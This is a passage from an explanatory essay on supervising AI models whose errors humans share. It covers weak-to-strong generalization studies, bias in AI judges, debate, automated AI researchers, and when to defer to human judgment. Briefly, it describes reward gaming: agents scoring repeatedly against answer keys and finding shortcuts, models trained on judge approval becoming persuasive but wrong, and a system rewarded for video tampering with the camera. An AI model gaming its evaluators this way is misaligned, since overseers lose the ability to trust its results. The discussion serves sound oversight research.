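Li and Cai also show that comparing supervisors cannot expose an error they share. If one supervisor's error is c + d₁ and the other's is c + d₂, their labels differ by d₁ − d₂, and the shared error c cancels out. In one of their examples, each of two supervisors gives the same labels in two possible worlds. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other, and no method can tell the worlds apart without some correct labels. The number of correct labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many differences between them remain unresolved,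 and doesn't grow with the student's size. But those labels have to be right where the supervisors are wrong, so labels from another expert won't help if that expert shares the error.

A supervisor's mistakes can also depend on which cases it learned from. A model that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may identify the animal by the background. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyze supervisors with this weakness. A student model trained on enough of the supervisor's labels improves on the supervisor if unusual cases, such as a cow in a desert, are as common in the supervisor's training data as in the examples it labels. If the proportions differ, the student may not improve on the supervisor, however many labels it gets. People are in a similar position when they learned their trade on ordinary cases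 and must judge a model's answers to unusual ones.

Another approach is to discard doubtful labels before training. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network on questions with known answers to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity, whether its answer was right. They then used the network to choose reliable labels on new sets of questions. On general-knowledge questions, students trained on the chosen labels did as well as students trained on correct labels in five of eight settings, better in one and worse in two.

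The results for one student with 13 billion parameters also depend heavily on how researchers measure success. Its supervisor was right only 43.1% of the time. The table shows PGR, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures, next to the measure Uzunoğlu and colleagues prefer, which uses the student's own accuracy before training as its baseline.

| Labels used for training | Student's accuracy | PGR | Gain recovered from student's own start |
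|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 81% | 0% |
| Random selection of the supervisor's labels | 74.7% | 83% | 12% |
| Labels on which two supervisors agreed | 76.7% | 88% | 39% |
| Labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9% | 99% | 96% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

The student's PGR was 81% before any training, because it could already answer most of the questions correctly. A high PGR therefore doesn't always mean that the student learned much from weak supervision.

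Agreement between two supervisors was a much poorer filter than the trust function. Shared errors would explain this, although weak supervisors may also agree mainly on easy questions, which teach the student little. The trust function learns from an answer key, so if the key contains a human mistake, the function will learn to trust that mistake. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found the trust function less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

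In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find better methods, using a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against the correct labels. The student never trained on those labels, but the search for a method depended on them. Nobody could run such a search on questions that people can't answer. On a mathematics test, the agents also found a shortcut unrelated to supervision, which was to choose the most frequent answer to a problem because it was often right.

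Wen and colleagues found that their best method carried over to mathematics and coding tests. Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, improved a full-scale Claude model by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Even a PGR of 1 on chat comparisons would mean only that the student matched the recorded preferences, not that those preferences were wise.

### AI models as judges

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge other models, partly because human judgments are slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They also used CAPA, their measure of error overlap, to measure how similar each judge was to each model. Every judge gave higher scores to models more like itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because models similar to a good judge tend to be accurate.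 After they controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

The bias was large enough to reverse a ranking. A judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model from Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

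A judge can overrate models similar to itself without favoring them for being similar. If it has learned a wrong answer, it will mark that answer as right whichever model gives it, and similar models give it more often. Using a judge from another company therefore helps only to the extent that the two companies' models make different mistakes.

Finding judges that don't share a model's errors may be getting harder. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped. Overlap was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. We can't tell from the study what caused the trend or whether it has continued in the models of 2026.

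Greater capability alone doesn't seem to stop models from favoring their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased toward their own answers and were sometimes more so.

AI reviewers can still be useful. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper that compared AI reviews of unpublished research papers with reviews by well-paid experts. An AI judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. The AI judge's preference alone would mean little, since a model may favor another model's work, but the editors had no such reason to prefer the AI reviews. However, the editors could not judge whether a review had missed an error that the whole field makes.

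An AI reviewer can be worth adding even if it is less accurate than an expert. In the example with 1,000 departures from human judgment, adding a second expert who copied the first expert half the time raised the share of correct approvals from 53% to 61%. Suppose the second reviewer is an AI model that wrongly approves 10% of the worse answers, twice the expert's rate, but makes its mistakes independently of the first expert's. If it also approves half of the better answers, 25 better and four or five worse ones pass both reviews, so about 85% of the approvals are right. A developer choosing a second reviewer should therefore measure error overlap as well as accuracy.

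### Debate and convincing mistakes

In a debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge who might not have found the right one alone. The hope is that judging an answer is easier than producing it, especially when an opponent points out its flaws. Suppose hearing both sides leads the reviewer to approve 80% of the better answers and only 2% of the worse ones. Then 82% of approvals are right, up from 53%. But if the arguments just make every answer more persuasive, so that the reviewer approves 80% of the better answers and 15% of the worse ones, the figure falls to 37%.

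Debate can expose a mistake only if one side argues against it. Two models that learned the same false belief may never challenge it, and if one did, it would have to persuade a judge who also holds that belief. Before AlphaGo, someone who argued for early 3-3 invasions would probably have lost a debate judged by Go professionals. Debaters have a better chance when they can point to something the judge can verify, such as a contradiction between two answers or a step that a proof checker rejects. Goel and colleagues consider debate promising, but their similarity measure covers multiple-choice questions, so researchers still need to study how errors shared between debaters affect free-form debate.

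The risk is greater when developers reward a model for a judge's approval. If a judge approves better but unfamiliar answers 50% of the time and wrong but polished ones 60% of the time, training on approval would make the polished wrong answers more common. In the vault example, rewarding a system for good-looking video can likewise reward it for tampering with the camera.

Developers can check for this effect by testing the model on questions with an answer key before and after training. If the judge's approval rate rises from 60% to 80% while accuracy stays at 50%, the model has become better at convincing the judge without improving at the task. The test may still miss mistakes on questions without an answer key, where the judge is most likely to need help.

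### Do people keep what machines discover?

A better answer does little good if the people who see it return to their old habits. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) tested whether people would do so in a planning game. The 177 participants chose eight moves through a network of six points, winning or losing money on each move. In half of the networks, good routes tended to involve an early loss, which people are inclined to avoid. The players formed chains of eight, in which each watched the previous player's route and saw its score, then had 15 seconds to enter their own.

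In half of the chains, an algorithm replaced the second player. The researchers designed it to be about as good as a person but more willing to accept early losses. The people right after it did better, but the gain soon disappeared. Players copied a route less faithfully when it went against their habit of avoiding losses, so such routes died out.

A larger experiment, described in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), had a more hopeful result. In it, 1,155 people played a similar game in which the best strategy was always to accept early losses. There were 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three of the first-generation players were machines that had practiced on 1,000 networks. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the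 previous generation, chose one to learn from and practiced that player's moves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

About 90% of the people who could learn from a machine chose to do so. In nine of the 15 populations with machines, people were still using the strategy in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. In each generation of these 15 populations, about 30% to 50% of people could describe the strategy in writing, which suggests that they understood it. In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered it.

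The two experiments differ in too many ways to show exactly why the strategy survived in one and not the other. In the later one, people could choose whom to learn from, and the machines were much better than any human player. A simulation in the 2025 paper suggests that being able to choose mattered. Machines had a lasting effect when simulated players copied the best performer of the previous generation, but not when they copied someone at random.

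Go professionals had a similar advantage, since programs gave them an estimated chance of winning after every move. In fields where nobody can see how well an answer worked, people may behave more like the players in the 2022 chains. Even grandmasters sometimes do this, as when they considered AlphaZero's move and then chose something more familiar. But visible scores would spread a mistaken strategy just as effectively if they measured the wrong thing.

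### Deferring to people or trusting outcomes

Developers who can't tell whether a departure from human judgment is an improvement could reject it until they know more. This policy is often sensible, since most departures may well be mistakes. In the reviewer example, someone who rejected all 1,000 would be right 900 times. Whether to be less strict depends on the stakes. If a good departure gains G and a bad one loses L, accepting one is worthwhile on average only if the chance p that it is good satisfies

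p > L / (L + G)

When the gain and the loss are equal, p must be above 50%, so one reviewer's approval, at 53%, is barely enough. If a bad departure does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, p must be above 91%. Approval by two independent reviewers gives 92%, which is just enough, but approval by two who share half their judgments gives only 61%. If, for example, a mistake could kill a patient and the reviewers all trained in the same way, there is a good case for staying with established practice.

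A model that always defers to people cannot improve on their judgment. If Go programs had deferred to professionals about the early 3-3 invasion, the professionals would have had no reason to change their minds. Deference also doesn't correct mistakes that people and the model share.

Where measured results are available, they can replace human judgment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents develop training methods to reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery, and scored the methods on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The paper cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people with flawed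 judgment miss the automated researchers' errors. Yueh-Han and colleagues consider their own task safer because they can use a benchmark to test whether a method works.

People wrote the benchmarks, so if everyone who tests for deception overlooks the same form of it, a method could score well without addressing that form. The researchers also tried the best methods on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. Those checks would reveal a method that only worked on one test, but probably not a gap in how people think about deception. A score is most trustworthy when it directly measures the result people care about, such as whether a game was won or a proof is correct.

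Developers can combine the two policies by generally deferring to people while testing a small sample of answers against real outcomes. The sample should include answers the reviewer rejected. In the example, the reviewer rejected 905 answers, of which 50 were better than human judgment, so a random 100 of those rejected would include about five or six of the better ones. Finding them would show the developer that the reviewer was rejecting about as many improvements as it approved.

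The sample should also include answers that nobody disputes. If people and the model agree on 9,000 questions and are both wrong on 300 of them, testing a random 300 of the agreed answers would turn up about ten shared errors. Such testing is slow and expensive, and many managers would find it hard to justify for questions that everyone thinks are settled. In medicine or the courts it may also be unethical, because testing an answer can mean withholding a treatment that every doctor recommends or releasing someone whom every judge would jail.
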